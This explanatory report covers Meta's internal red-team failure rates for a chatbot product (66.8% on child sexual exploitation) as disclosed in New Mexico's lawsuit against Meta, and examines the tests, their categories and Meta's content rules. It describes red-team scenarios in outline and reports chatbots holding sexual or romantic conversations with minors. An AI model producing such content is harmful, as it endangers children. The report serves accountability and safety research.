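# Meta's internal red-team failure rates on child exploitation scenarios

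## What were the figures, and what was the case about?

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also makes chatbots, and it tests them by trying to make them misbehave. According to an internal Meta report dated 6 June 2025, one chatbot product failed 66.8% of the tests on "child sexual exploitation", 63.6% of those on "sex related crimes/violent crimes/hate" and 54.8% of those on "suicide and self harm". On 16 February 2026 Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), described the report in court in Santa Fe, where the state of New Mexico was suing Meta over the safety of children on its platforms. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported the numbers the same day and is the source of most of what the public knows about them.

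The failure rate is the share of tests in a category that Meta scored as failures. In the child exploitation category, the product failed about two tests in three. The format of the tests is not public, so one test could have been a single message or a long conversation.

According to Axios, Meta replied that it never launched the product and that red teaming, the kind of testing involved, is meant to provoke bad answers.

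### The witness

McCoy is a professor at NYU's engineering school and, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's profile page, *Damon McCoy*, co-directs that centre. He also belongs to a research group that carried out one of the first security analyses of a modern car. That work has something in common with chatbot testing, since security researchers routinely attack a system to find out how it fails.

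*Expert stresses Meta products' addictive nature in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) describes McCoy as an expert "hired by the state", and so not a neutral party, who analysed Meta's internal documents for the jury. The state had obtained those documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The tests were Meta's, and McCoy read and explained the results.

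The court admitted him on 12 February as an expert in "social media integrity systems" ("integrity" is the industry's word for keeping abuse and harmful content off a platform). On 13 February he testified about design features such as autoplay and endless scroll, which he said people inside Meta regarded as addictive. On 16 February he told the court that Meta had released its chatbot features and Reels, its short-video feature, without testing them properly (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). That claim is slightly at odds with the failure rates, which are evidence that Meta did test at least one product. Both can be right only if Meta tested too late or released something despite what it found, and the parties disagree about whether the product in the June 2025 report ever reached the public.

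McCoy had also criticised Meta before. *C4D and the Courts*, a page by Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group he co-directs, calls him a key witness and says the trial drew on the group's research into Instagram's failures to protect children. His co-author on that research, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, also testified. This doesn't make the three numbers less reliable, since Meta produced them. But an expert for the state had good reason to show the jury a report with high failure rates rather than one with low rates, so the June 2025 report may not be typical of Meta's tests.

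### New Mexico v. Meta

The case began on 5 December 2023, when Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, filed a complaint about Facebook and Instagram in state court. The complaint followed an undercover online investigation by his office, Newsday (2023) reported. Torrez alleged that the two platforms let adults ask children for sexually explicit images and let users trade "enormous volumes" of child sexual abuse material, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Platforms Connects Children With Predators, New Mexico Says* (2023).

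Those accounts of the filing do not mention chatbots, which is unsurprising because Meta had announced its assistant only that September. The tool that would let the public make their own chatbots was more than seven months away, and the June 2025 report came a year and a half after the state sued. Chatbots became part of the case later, after a dispute over Meta's records.

The complaint claimed that Meta had broken the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's consumer protection law, and that its platforms were a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large (Digital Policy Alert, *New Mexico Attorney General's Office filed consumer protection lawsuit against Meta Platforms*). The court tried the two kinds of claim separately, and *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* explains the division (New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, 2026).

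A jury heard the consumer protection claim between 2 February and 24 March 2026. The jurors had to consider what risks Meta's platforms carried and whether the company's statements or silences had misled people about them. The judge told them to count violations by working out how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026) quotes Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff telling the jury, "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone." Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) reports that Meta faced possible penalties of more than $2 billion by the time the jury began to deliberate.

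In a trial about disclosure, a lawyer can use an internal test result to show what the company knew on a given date and compare that with what it was telling the public. Meta (2024) had told the public that it ran "extensive red teaming exercises in areas like child exploitation" and addressed the vulnerabilities it found. A juror could read a 66.8% failure rate as a sign that the danger was much greater than such a statement suggests, or as proof that the exercises were real and found problems. Whether Meta had released the product also matters, because it is hard to mislead consumers about something they were never offered. Even if the product was unreleased, the report might show what Meta knew about the weaknesses of its chatbots in general, if that product shared a model or safeguards with the released ones.

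Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury, from 4 to 22 May. The state sought abatement, meaning court-ordered steps to end the nuisance. The judge had kept most of the nuisance evidence from the jury to avoid confusing jurors, but in his own decision he drew on evidence from both phases, which included McCoy's February testimony. Both the jury and the judge found against Meta, and the judgment of 6 August 2026 includes an order about chatbots.

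Still, chatbots were a small part of the case, taking up four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs. The First Judicial District Court cites McCoy only on addictive design. It relies on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, for the dangers of chatbots. Levine testified in May about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualized interactions. The judgment mentions neither the June 2025 report nor its failure rates.

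(New Mexico also won a much larger sum from Meta in October 2026, the $25 billion in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). That was a separate case, about privacy on Facebook.)

### Red teaming

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it produce responses its rules forbid. *Red teaming for GenAI harms*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes it as "attacking" a model with a range of prompts to see whether it can generate harmful content. The testers can then try to close the gaps they find, for instance with a filter that blocks such content.

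Suppose a cinema chain has a chatbot that recommends films but must never give away an ending. A red team testing that rule might ask outright how a film ends, claim to have seen it already, or ask for a bedtime story with the same plot. If the chatbot gives the ending away in 30 of 50 attempts, its failure rate is 60%. Hardly any ordinary customers would get a spoiler, because they rarely behave like that. The rate measures how often the rule fails when people try to break it with the particular tricks those testers chose.

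Companies red-team products both before and after release. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from a technology industry child-safety group, recommends testing before launch so that companies can fix problems before anyone exploits them, and says that companies may repeat the testing when the model or product changes materially. Meta's red-teaming of a product in mid-2025 therefore does not show whether the product was already in use.

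Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023), published well before the trial, reported that teams of experts had spent "thousands of hours" stress-testing the models behind the company's new chatbots, looking for unexpected uses and fixing weaknesses. The three failure rates are evidence only that Meta found weaknesses. Judging how well it fixed them would require rates from the same tests after the fixes, and none are public.

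### Meta AI, AI characters and AI Studio

Reports about "Meta's chatbots" can mean quite different things.

Meta AI is the company's general assistant, its counterpart to ChatGPT. People use it inside apps they already have to ask questions, plan trips or make images. The online-safety organisation ConnectSafely wrote Meta's *Parent's guide to generative AI* and revised it on 29 April 2025, less than six weeks before the date on the internal report. The guide describes an assistant running on Llama 4, then Meta's newest language model. Users could talk to it one to one or call it into a group chat. The assistant now runs on a newer model, Muse Spark, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced in April 2026. Meta has since been bringing that model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads and its smart glasses, so the June 2025 tests were not of the model people use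 today.

AI characters are chatbots with a persona. Meta made some of them, and users made many others. Meta's *Building generative AI responsibly* distinguishes "fictional and historical characters" from Meta AI, "the helpful assistant". A character has a name and a manner of speaking, and its purpose is often to provide company more than to do tasks. Meta has advertised some mundane examples, including a chef's guide to local dining customs and a talking stress ball.

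AI Studio is Meta's tool for making chatbot characters. It began rolling out in the US on 29 July 2024, when Meta (2024) invited anyone to choose a character's name, personality, tone and picture, and keep the character private, share it with friends or make it public. A test of "AI Studio" could therefore well mean a test of the characters people make with it. In August 2026 Meta stopped people from creating or editing characters but left existing ones running.

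The difference matters for child safety because Meta has given teenagers different access to the assistant and the AI characters. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), a post by the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, promised parents a switch to turn off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with AI characters, while the assistant would stay available. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters altogether but again left them the assistant. *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) pointed out that the suspension came days before the New Mexico trial. A 66.8% failure rate would have different implications for an assistant open to every teenager on Instagram than for a character that teenagers could not reach.

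### What the figures leave open

If the cinema's chatbot had failed 60% of its tests, people would want to know which tricks the testers had tried, whether a broad hint counted as giving the ending away, and whether the testers had used the chatbot on the cinema's website or a draft. The public information about Meta's report has the same gaps, and they are more serious there.

The public knows little about the scenarios beyond three category labels. "Child sexual exploitation" could cover both tests in which the user appears to be a child and tests in which an adult asks for sexual content about children. These are different dangers, and a chatbot might handle one well and the other badly. The second label combines sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the 63.6%.

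The scoring is just as uncertain. *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice from McCoy's engineering school, NYU Tandon, reports that Meta's chatbots violated "content policies up to 67% of the time". This suggests that a failure was a response that broke Meta's own content rules. But such rules can forbid anything from detailed help with a crime to a clumsy answer that omits a helpline number, and a failure rate counts both equally unless the scorers graded them by severity.

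The sources also describe the tested product differently. The NYU notice refers to Meta's "AI chatbots" in general, whereas the Axios headline is about a single "unreleased" product. It is also unclear how much of the product the tests covered. Meta wrote in 2023 that it trains its models to avoid harmful replies and also runs separate software that filters out harmful replies before users see them. If the testers used a model without that filter, the rates are a poor guide to what a user of the finished product would have seen.

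## How did an internal Meta report become public?

New Mexico's lawyers obtained Meta's unpublished June 2025 report through discovery, and an expert showed it to a jury. A journalist watching the trial on video wrote down the numbers. Meta had resisted at several points in this process. Two US senators had asked the company about its red teaming months before the trial.

### The senators' letters

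On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's Content Risk Standards, an internal rulebook on what its chatbots may say, had allowed romantic conversations with children. The next day Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on crime, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. Hawley (2025) announced an investigation and gave Meta until 19 September to produce safety reviews, incident logs and "red-team reports" that mentioned minors, sexual role-play, self-harm or criminal exploitation. He also requested anything Meta's staff had prepared for senior leaders about those risks.

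The June 2025 report was ten weeks old by then, and its categories closely match Hawley's description, so a complete reply would have had to include it.

Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, wrote to Meta on 8 September and asked for a reply by 29 September. His main demand was that Meta stop minors from using its chatbots at all, but Markey (2025) also asked whether Meta used the Content Risk Standards in red teaming and whether the testers had access to them. The answer might show which rules the testers were applying, which would help in interpreting the failure rates. In October 2023, Meta had answered an earlier letter from him about chatbots, but according to Markey it ignored his question about whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young users.

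The failure rates did not reach the public through Congress, though Meta may have replied to Senator Hawley, Senator Markey or both. The senators had sent letters, not subpoenas, so Meta had some freedom to decide how much to hand over. New Mexico was already suing the company and could ask a judge to order it to hand over more.

### The dispute over chatbot records

The state asked Meta for internal records about its chatbots. Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* described two motions in which the attorney general's office accused Meta of refusing to "fully produce" them. The state also wanted to question Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claimed that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on young people's safety. Meta's lawyers responded by email that the records and Sattizahn's testimony were irrelevant and went beyond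 an earlier court order.

In a filing on 10 October 2025, Meta also objected that the request was "entirely infeasible" with two months left to gather facts and four months until trial, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits*.

Both objections had some basis. The state's complaint predated most of Meta's chatbots, and collecting every relevant record about a whole line of products can take a long time. But people use those chatbots inside Facebook and Instagram, so the link to the case was plausible. The objection about time is also much weaker when applied to a single finished report.

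The state won at a hearing on 7 November, though Axios noted at the time that it was unclear which records Meta would have to produce. The only documented detail about how the June 2025 report emerged is that McCoy, the state's expert, had access to the material Meta turned over in discovery. The November order is the most likely reason the report was in that material, since Meta had argued until then that chatbots had no place in the case. However, the state's complaint that Meta had not "fully" produced its chatbot records suggests that Meta had produced some of them, and the report could have been among those.

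### Meta's attempt to keep chatbots out of the trial

Documents that one side hands over in discovery often stay with the lawyers unless someone uses them in court. Meta tried to have the case dismissed before that could happen, but Judge Biedscheid rejected its requests at a hearing on 12 January 2026 and set the case for trial, according to KANW's *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation* (2026).

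Meta also asked the judge to limit what the jury could hear. Such requests are routine before a trial, because a judge can exclude irrelevant or prejudicial evidence. According to Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026), Meta's requests covered Zuckerberg's time at Harvard, the company's wealth, self-harm, harms across the state, and chatbots. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had previously defended Meta, told Wired that some of the requests were standard but that others, including the one about chatbots, seemed "quite aggressive". He added that an outsider could not easily know whether Meta had a specific reason for them.

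Two of those requests would have applied to the June 2025 report, since it is about a chatbot and one of its three categories is "suicide and self harm".

The press coverage doesn't report Biedscheid's ruling on the chatbot request, but he can't have granted it in full, because McCoy discussed chatbot tests in front of the jury on 16 February. Meta seems to have had more success on statewide harms, since the judge kept most of the nuisance evidence for the later trial without a jury. It did not get a complete ban on mentions of self-harm, as a psychiatrist testified about self-harm among her young patients on 26 February.

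The chatbot evidence might also have been admitted because Meta withdrew or narrowed the request, or because Biedscheid allowed it for a limited purpose, such as comparison with particular public statements. Chatbots were evidently more than a passing subject, since New Mexico's First Judicial District Court later remarked on Meta's "exasperated surprise" that teenagers and others did not use the chatbots as intended.

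### How Axios got the numbers

Meta had asked Biedscheid to ban video coverage of the trial. He refused, citing New Mexico's presumption in favour of open courtrooms and his own experience with cameras at long civil trials, according to Siegel (2026) in *Bellwether META Social Media Safety Trial Begins In New Mexico*. Courtroom View Network, a company that films civil trials, recorded the trial for other media and broadcast it live. Dozens of reporters followed it remotely.

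Without that decision, the report probably would not have become public. Another jury trial about Meta and young users opened in Los Angeles the same week, and the judge there refused every request for a camera. Axios also did not expect lawyers to use chatbot evidence in the California cases, which were about features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

In its story about the New Mexico testimony, Axios wrote that it had "viewed" the red-teaming results on Courtroom View Network. This suggests that its reporter took the figures from the broadcast and did not have a copy of the report. If so, the reporter could record only what McCoy read out or showed on screen. That would explain why the story gives three categories and three percentages but not the number of tests or the scoring method.

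Hughes also covered McCoy's 16 February testimony for the legal news service MLex. Non-subscribers can read only one sentence of the article, about McCoy's claim of inadequate testing. It confirms that McCoy used internal documents to criticise the chatbots, but it doesn't include the failure rates.

The exact numbers come from one news organisation's viewing of a video. They are probably right, because Meta had good reason to correct a wrong figure, and the reply that Axios reported instead addressed the purpose of the tests and whether the product had launched.

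### The two versions of the Axios story

Axios's original headline was "Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots, per its own tests", and the story noted that Meta had not immediately responded to a request for comment. After Meta replied, Axios added the company's statement and changed the headline to "Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found".

The change to the headline matters because a parent who read the original would have concluded that children were at risk from chatbots already available to them. The revised headline is about a single product that, if Meta is right, no child ever used.

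The original text already contained a hint of this. The sentences that gave the three rates referred to "its product", in the singular, while the opening and the summary of McCoy's testimony referred to Meta's "chatbots". A background paragraph then mentioned AI Studio and the pause in teenagers' access to AI characters. Axios did not claim that the tested product was AI Studio, but a reader could easily get that impression.

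Axios' revised headline still presents failed tests as failures to protect children, as the original did. The article originally opened by saying that Meta's chatbots "fail to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time". "Of the time" suggests everyday use rather than red teaming. There is also no evidence that any minors took part in Meta's tests.

Other websites took the wording further from the evidence:

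- GMT8 Press' *Internal testing by Meta shows that their AI chatbot failed* (2026), published a day after the testimony, changed "nearly 70% of the time" to "nearly 70% of cases", which sounds like a count of real children. It also called the witness "Damian McCloy" and gave 6 June 2025 as the date on which the court saw the report, almost eight months before the trial began.
- Rallies' *Meta AI Chatbot Halted After Failing to Block 66.8% of Exploitation Content* turned the rate into a share of content. Someone who saw only that headline might think that Meta's filters were missing two thirds of the child abuse material on its platforms. The tests were of a chatbot's behaviour, and the article itself does attribute the figure to red teaming.
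- NYU Tandon kept the original Axios headline on its website and left out Meta's position that the product was unreleased, though it did at least describe the failures as policy violations.

Meta ran red-team tests on a chatbot product that it says it never launched, and it scored 66.8% of the tests labelled "child sexual exploitation" as failures.

### What the public can and cannot read

No public copy of the June 2025 report or transcript of the testimony about it has turned up, but a recording of the testimony exists. Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) lists a session on 16 February with the state's witnesses but has no transcript or exhibits. The network filmed only what happened in front of the jury, so its recordings will not include any argument the lawyers had in the jury's absence about whether to admit the chatbot evidence.

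| Material | What is available |
|---|---|
| The June 2025 report | Three category names, three failure rates and the date, all through Axios |
| McCoy's testimony of 16 February 2026 | A video recording; no public transcript located |
| Press reports of that testimony | The Axios story, with copies of its original text; the opening sentence of Hughes' report |
| The November 2025 order on chatbot records | A short account by Axios, based on court documents |
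| Meta's request to exclude chatbots | A description by Wired; no ruling located |
| The senators' letters | Full text of both; no replies from Meta located |
| The August 2026 judgment | Full text, which does not mention the report |

The judgment helps narrow down where the testimony is in the transcript, because New Mexico's First Judicial District Court gives a page number whenever it relies on a witness. It last cites McCoy at page 2,877, from Friday 13 February. By page 3,550, on Tuesday 17 February, another expert, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, was on the stand. McCoy's testimony about the chatbot tests should therefore be in the roughly 670 pages between those two citations, which probably also cover the end of Friday's session and the start of Tuesday's.

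The report itself would be harder to request. The court gives exhibit numbers for the internal Meta documents it cites (a 2020 presentation on teenagers is plaintiff's exhibit 00362), but it did not cite this report, so its citations don't provide a number to use in a request. It is also unclear whether the state entered the whole report into evidence. McCoy may have shown the jury only a page or two.

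For now, the recording is the best source of further detail. It should include any part of the report that McCoy put on the screen and any questions Meta's lawyers asked him about it. The original Axios story doesn't cover cross-examination, when Meta could have challenged his reading of the numbers in front of the jury.

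## Which scenarios did Meta test?

Axios reported three category names: "child sexual exploitation", "sex related crimes/violent crimes/hate" and "suicide and self harm". In red teaming, a category like these usually has a written definition that testers use to decide what to try. Meta hasn't published the definitions behind the June 2025 report, but it has published definitions of five hazards with almost identical names for its safety tool Llama Guard.

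### Three harms in one figure

The 63.6% failure rate for the second category could combine very different rates for sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate. If Meta ran 1,000 tests on each harm, the product would have failed 1,908 of 3,000 tests. That could mean 636 failures on each harm, or 950 on hate, 850 on violent crimes and only 108 on sex-related crimes. If Meta ran many more tests on one harm than on the others, the combined rate mostly reflects that harm.

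So the 63.6% is a poor guide to child safety. Insults about a religion could account for a large share of it.

### Llama Guard and the MLCommons list

Llama Guard is a language model that developers can run alongside a chatbot to classify text as safe or unsafe. They give it a conversation and a list of forbidden categories. If it labels the text unsafe, it also lists one or more categories that apply. It can check a user's message on its own, or the chatbot's reply in the context of that message.

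Llama Guard 4 was the current version in June 2025. AI Viewer's *Meta*, a page in a catalogue of AI models, dates it to 29 April 2025. Meta's technical description, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists "Child Sexual Exploitation", "Sex-Related Crimes" and "Violent Crimes" among its hazards. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which describes an earlier version, lists the same three as well as "Hate" and "Suicide & Self-Harm". These five are the names that Axios reported, apart from small differences in capitalization and punctuation.

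Meta gives the definitions in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a developer guide that shortens some of the names (to "Child Exploitation", for example).

| Name reported by Axios | What Meta's definition forbids |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | Content that depicts child nudity, or that depicts, enables, encourages or excuses the sexual abuse of children |
| Sex related crimes | Content that enables, encourages or excuses sex crimes, such as trafficking, sexual assault, sexual harassment and lewd conduct |
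| Violent crimes | Content that enables, encourages or excuses unlawful violence towards people or animals, including terrorism, murder, kidnapping, hate crimes and child abuse |
| Hate | Content that is hateful towards people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sex, or that perpetuates negative stereotypes |
| Suicide and self harm | Content that enables, encourages or excuses suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |

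Some of these definitions are broader than the category names. For example, a chatbot that encouraged extreme dieting would fail a test on "suicide and self harm", so the failures behind the 54.8% failure rate may not mainly involve suicide.

The link between Llama Guard and the June 2025 report is inferred from their category names. Axios' account of the testimony doesn't mention Llama Guard. But all five names match, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, and "sex related crimes" is a less obvious heading than "hate" or "child sexual exploitation", which any safety team might choose.

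Meta based its list of hazard names on 13 from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and added a fourteenth for the misuse of tools that run code. The red team may therefore have taken the names directly from MLCommons. It may also have kept the names but changed the definitions, as Llama Guard allows developers to do, or judged the replies by Meta's separate internal rules for chatbots.

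*LLaMA Guard 4*, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), shows one way to build a test from such a list. QCRI sends a model unsafe prompts sorted by Llama Guard 4's categories, and a judge marks each response safe or unsafe. The score is the share of safe responses, so the failure rate is the share of unsafe ones. Meta may have done something similar, or its testers may have improvised long conversations.

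Nine other Llama Guard hazard categories don't appear in the reported figures, including "Sexual Content", which covers erotic material in general. McCoy may have shown the jury only part of the June 2025 report, so it might have given rates for these categories too.

### What "child sexual exploitation" could cover

At least three quite different kinds of scenario would fit the name.

A tester could pose as a child and see whether a character turns the conversation sexual. The potential victim in this scenario is the user, and a reply that would be merely crude to an adult can be abusive to a child. The tester therefore has to mention an age or use a teenager's account, and the result shows whether the product detects that the user is a minor and responds appropriately.

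A tester could also pose as an adult and start a sexual role-play with a character presented as a child. No child takes part, so checking the user's age would not help. But the chatbot could still produce sexualised material about children and make abuse seem normal to someone who may be drawn to it. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes the same argument about AI-generated abuse images. To prevent such role-play, Meta would have to stop people from making these characters or train its chatbots to refuse to play them.

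A tester could also pose as someone who wants help abusing a real child, such as advice on grooming. The child may never have used a chatbot. Very few users would make such a request, but a single useful answer could do great harm.

Any one of these scenarios could account for most of the 66.8% failure rate. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager use the chatbot would mostly want the rate for child users.

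The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a US Senate bill from Senators Curtis and Schiff, treats these dangers separately. One clause would forbid companies to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that instructs a child to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Another deals with chatbots that help users of any age create sexualised depictions of children.

Meta's Llama Guard definition fits the role-play and the requests for help better than it fits a conversation with a child. Explicit talk with a child might count as encouraging sexual abuse, or it might belong under "Sexual Content". Romantic talk that isn't explicit may fit neither. Llama Guard's standard input is also only the conversation, so it can't account for a teenager's age unless the conversation reveals it. If Meta used the definition unchanged, the 66.8% may have little bearing on the romantic chats with children that prompted Senator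 Hawley's investigation.

Axios' account of the testimony doesn't establish which of these scenarios Meta tested or whether any tester posed as a minor. Its original phrase about failing to "protect minors" would fit every scenario.

### The legal limits in the United States

A red team can break the law if its tests make an AI system produce child abuse images. In September 2025, three months after the date on Meta's report, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported that no US federal law protected companies or researchers who ran such tests. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing abuse material, but testers there could still face federal charges.

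It is less clear which AI-generated images are illegal. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography that involved no real children. Congress then wrote a narrower law, which covers computer-generated images only if they are obscene, according to *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, an article by the law firm Traverse Legal (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) also pointed to constitutional limits on prosecution. The question was still unsettled in November 2026, when *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasted American and British law. A company's testers might therefore not find out whether they had broken the law until after they were prosecuted.

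Testers can look for indirect evidence instead. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, reasons that a model able to make images of children and images of nude adults can probably combine the two. Removing either kind of image from the training data may not be enough to prevent this. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results in which a model still produced an image of a child wearing glasses after her team had filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children. The law discourages the most direct test of whether such filtering works.

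In 2024, Meta signed up to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated abuse material, but Thorn itself avoids some of this work. Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani that his colleagues would do more if they knew which parts were legally risky.

Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test in good faith. Because offenders might pose as testers, she would protect only a company's own employees and contractors. She has met political resistance from people who think big technology companies deserve punishment, not help. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a good-faith safe harbour, but the Arkansas example suggests that state laws alone won't solve the problem.

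Legal risk may not explain every gap in testing. The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has much interest in making its model safer.

No federal safe harbour has turned up since Mithani's article, though the law in this area is still changing.

### Britain's plan to authorise testers

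In Britain, too, companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI system could produce abuse material, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) acknowledged in a letter, *Crime and Policing Bill*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a charity that works to remove such material from the internet, warned that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating an illegal image.

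On 12 November 2025, the UK government proposed in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* to let ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. These testers could test models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, which also noted that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

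Parliament has since passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and its sections on testing came into force on 29 June 2026. However, the legal defence won't exist until the Secretary of State makes regulations to create it, and it will cover only people the Secretary of State has authorised. The regulations can include conditions and fees, and can make it a crime to break the conditions. The Act names no testers and sets no deadline for the regulations, so a company without authorisation still faces the same legal risk as before.

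All of this came too late to help with Meta's tests in June 2025.

### Text and images

Meta's testers would have faced much less legal risk testing text than images. The US law that Traverse Legal describes applies to pictures and other visual media, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's written replies. Text still carries some risk, because US courts can treat writing alone as obscene.

British law is stricter about text. It criminalises possession of a "paedophile manual", meaning an item that contains advice on sexually abusing children, and a chatbot's written advice could plausibly qualify. Hanson explained that the government had widened the testing defence beyond abuse material to cover content such as advice on grooming. The Act's list of offences therefore includes possessing such manuals and sending indecent messages over a public network.

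The 66.8% failure rate probably comes mostly or entirely from tests of written replies. If Meta had been testing for abuse images, a rate that high could mean that about two-thirds of its tests had produced possibly illegal pictures, and that it had recorded this in an internal report. A large company's lawyers would be very unlikely to approve that. Meta may still have run some image tests, for instance if it counted pictures that broke its rules but not the law. But the figure is weak evidence about whether the product could make child abuse images.

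The law may have affected the text tests too. The Technology Coalition advises red teams to imitate the methods of real offenders "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". Cautious testers might leave out the most extreme requests, which could distort the failure rate in either direction. A chatbot may refuse blatant requests more reliably than ambiguous ones, so leaving out the blatant ones would raise the rate. But if its safeguards failed on extreme requests, leaving those out would lower the rate and miss the worst failures.

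## What counted as a failure?

NYU Tandon's notice suggests that the failures were violating responses, meaning replies that broke Meta's own content rules. If so, the failure rates depend on those rules as well as on the chatbot. The rules about children were permissive at the time. The only Meta chatbot rulebook from mid-2025 that has become public, even in part, allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

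Meta tightened its rules within four months of the report, so it matters when each rule applied.

### The argument inside Meta in early 2024

Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024, while its staff were still arguing about how romantic the chatbots should be. New Mexico obtained some of the staff's messages through discovery, and they became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a Reuters story republished by LexisNexis, quotes several of them.

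In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would create romantic characters under 18 for adults. He didn't think it was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters because "it sexualizes minors".

In February an employee relayed word that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believed adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance and chatbots should not have sexually "explicit" conversations, at least with younger teenagers. But according to the summary of a 20 February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March two employees wrote that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s could use, and that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried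 that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He said that even these messages showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and under-18 romantic characters for adults. He has a point, because Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages cited in the filing. *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, notes that employees' claims about his decisions are not the same as evidence of them.

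What Meta decided to forbid matters more for the failure rates than who made the decision. Sinha, Davis and (by one account) Zuckerberg all opposed romance between adults and under-18 characters. The disagreement was mostly about teenagers' own conversations with chatbots. If Meta turned these positions into rules, a chatbot that played a child in an adult's romantic role-play would fail a test, but one that flirted with a 16-year-old user might pass.

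Still, these were arguments about what the rules should be, so a tester could not have applied them. Meta also had more than a year to change its position before the June 2025 report.

### The rulebook Reuters obtained

The Content Risk Standards are the best available guide to the rules in June 2025. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which also reprints a Reuters story, describes them as a document of more than 200 pages. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. It set minimum standards, so an acceptable reply was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

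The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A tester who applied them literally would not have counted some replies as failures, even though those replies would horrify most parents.

These passages were very probably in force on 6 June 2025. Meta removed them only after Reuters asked about them that August. Reuters doesn't report when Meta wrote them, but Meta is unlikely to have added them in the ten weeks between the June report and the Reuters story. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, so it would have been a strange time to relax the rules.

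Stone responded that the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced the policies inconsistently. If he was right, Meta had two contradictory sets of rules in June 2025, and the same "sensual" reply to a child could pass under one and fail under the other. Markey found it "inexplicable" that such an error could have got into a document that so many people had reviewed.

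The standards also affect the second category, which includes hate. They banned hate speech but allowed statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", such as race. Llama Guard's definition of hate covers negative stereotypes, so a racist paragraph could pass under the standards and fail under Llama Guard. In August 2025, Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had asked about.

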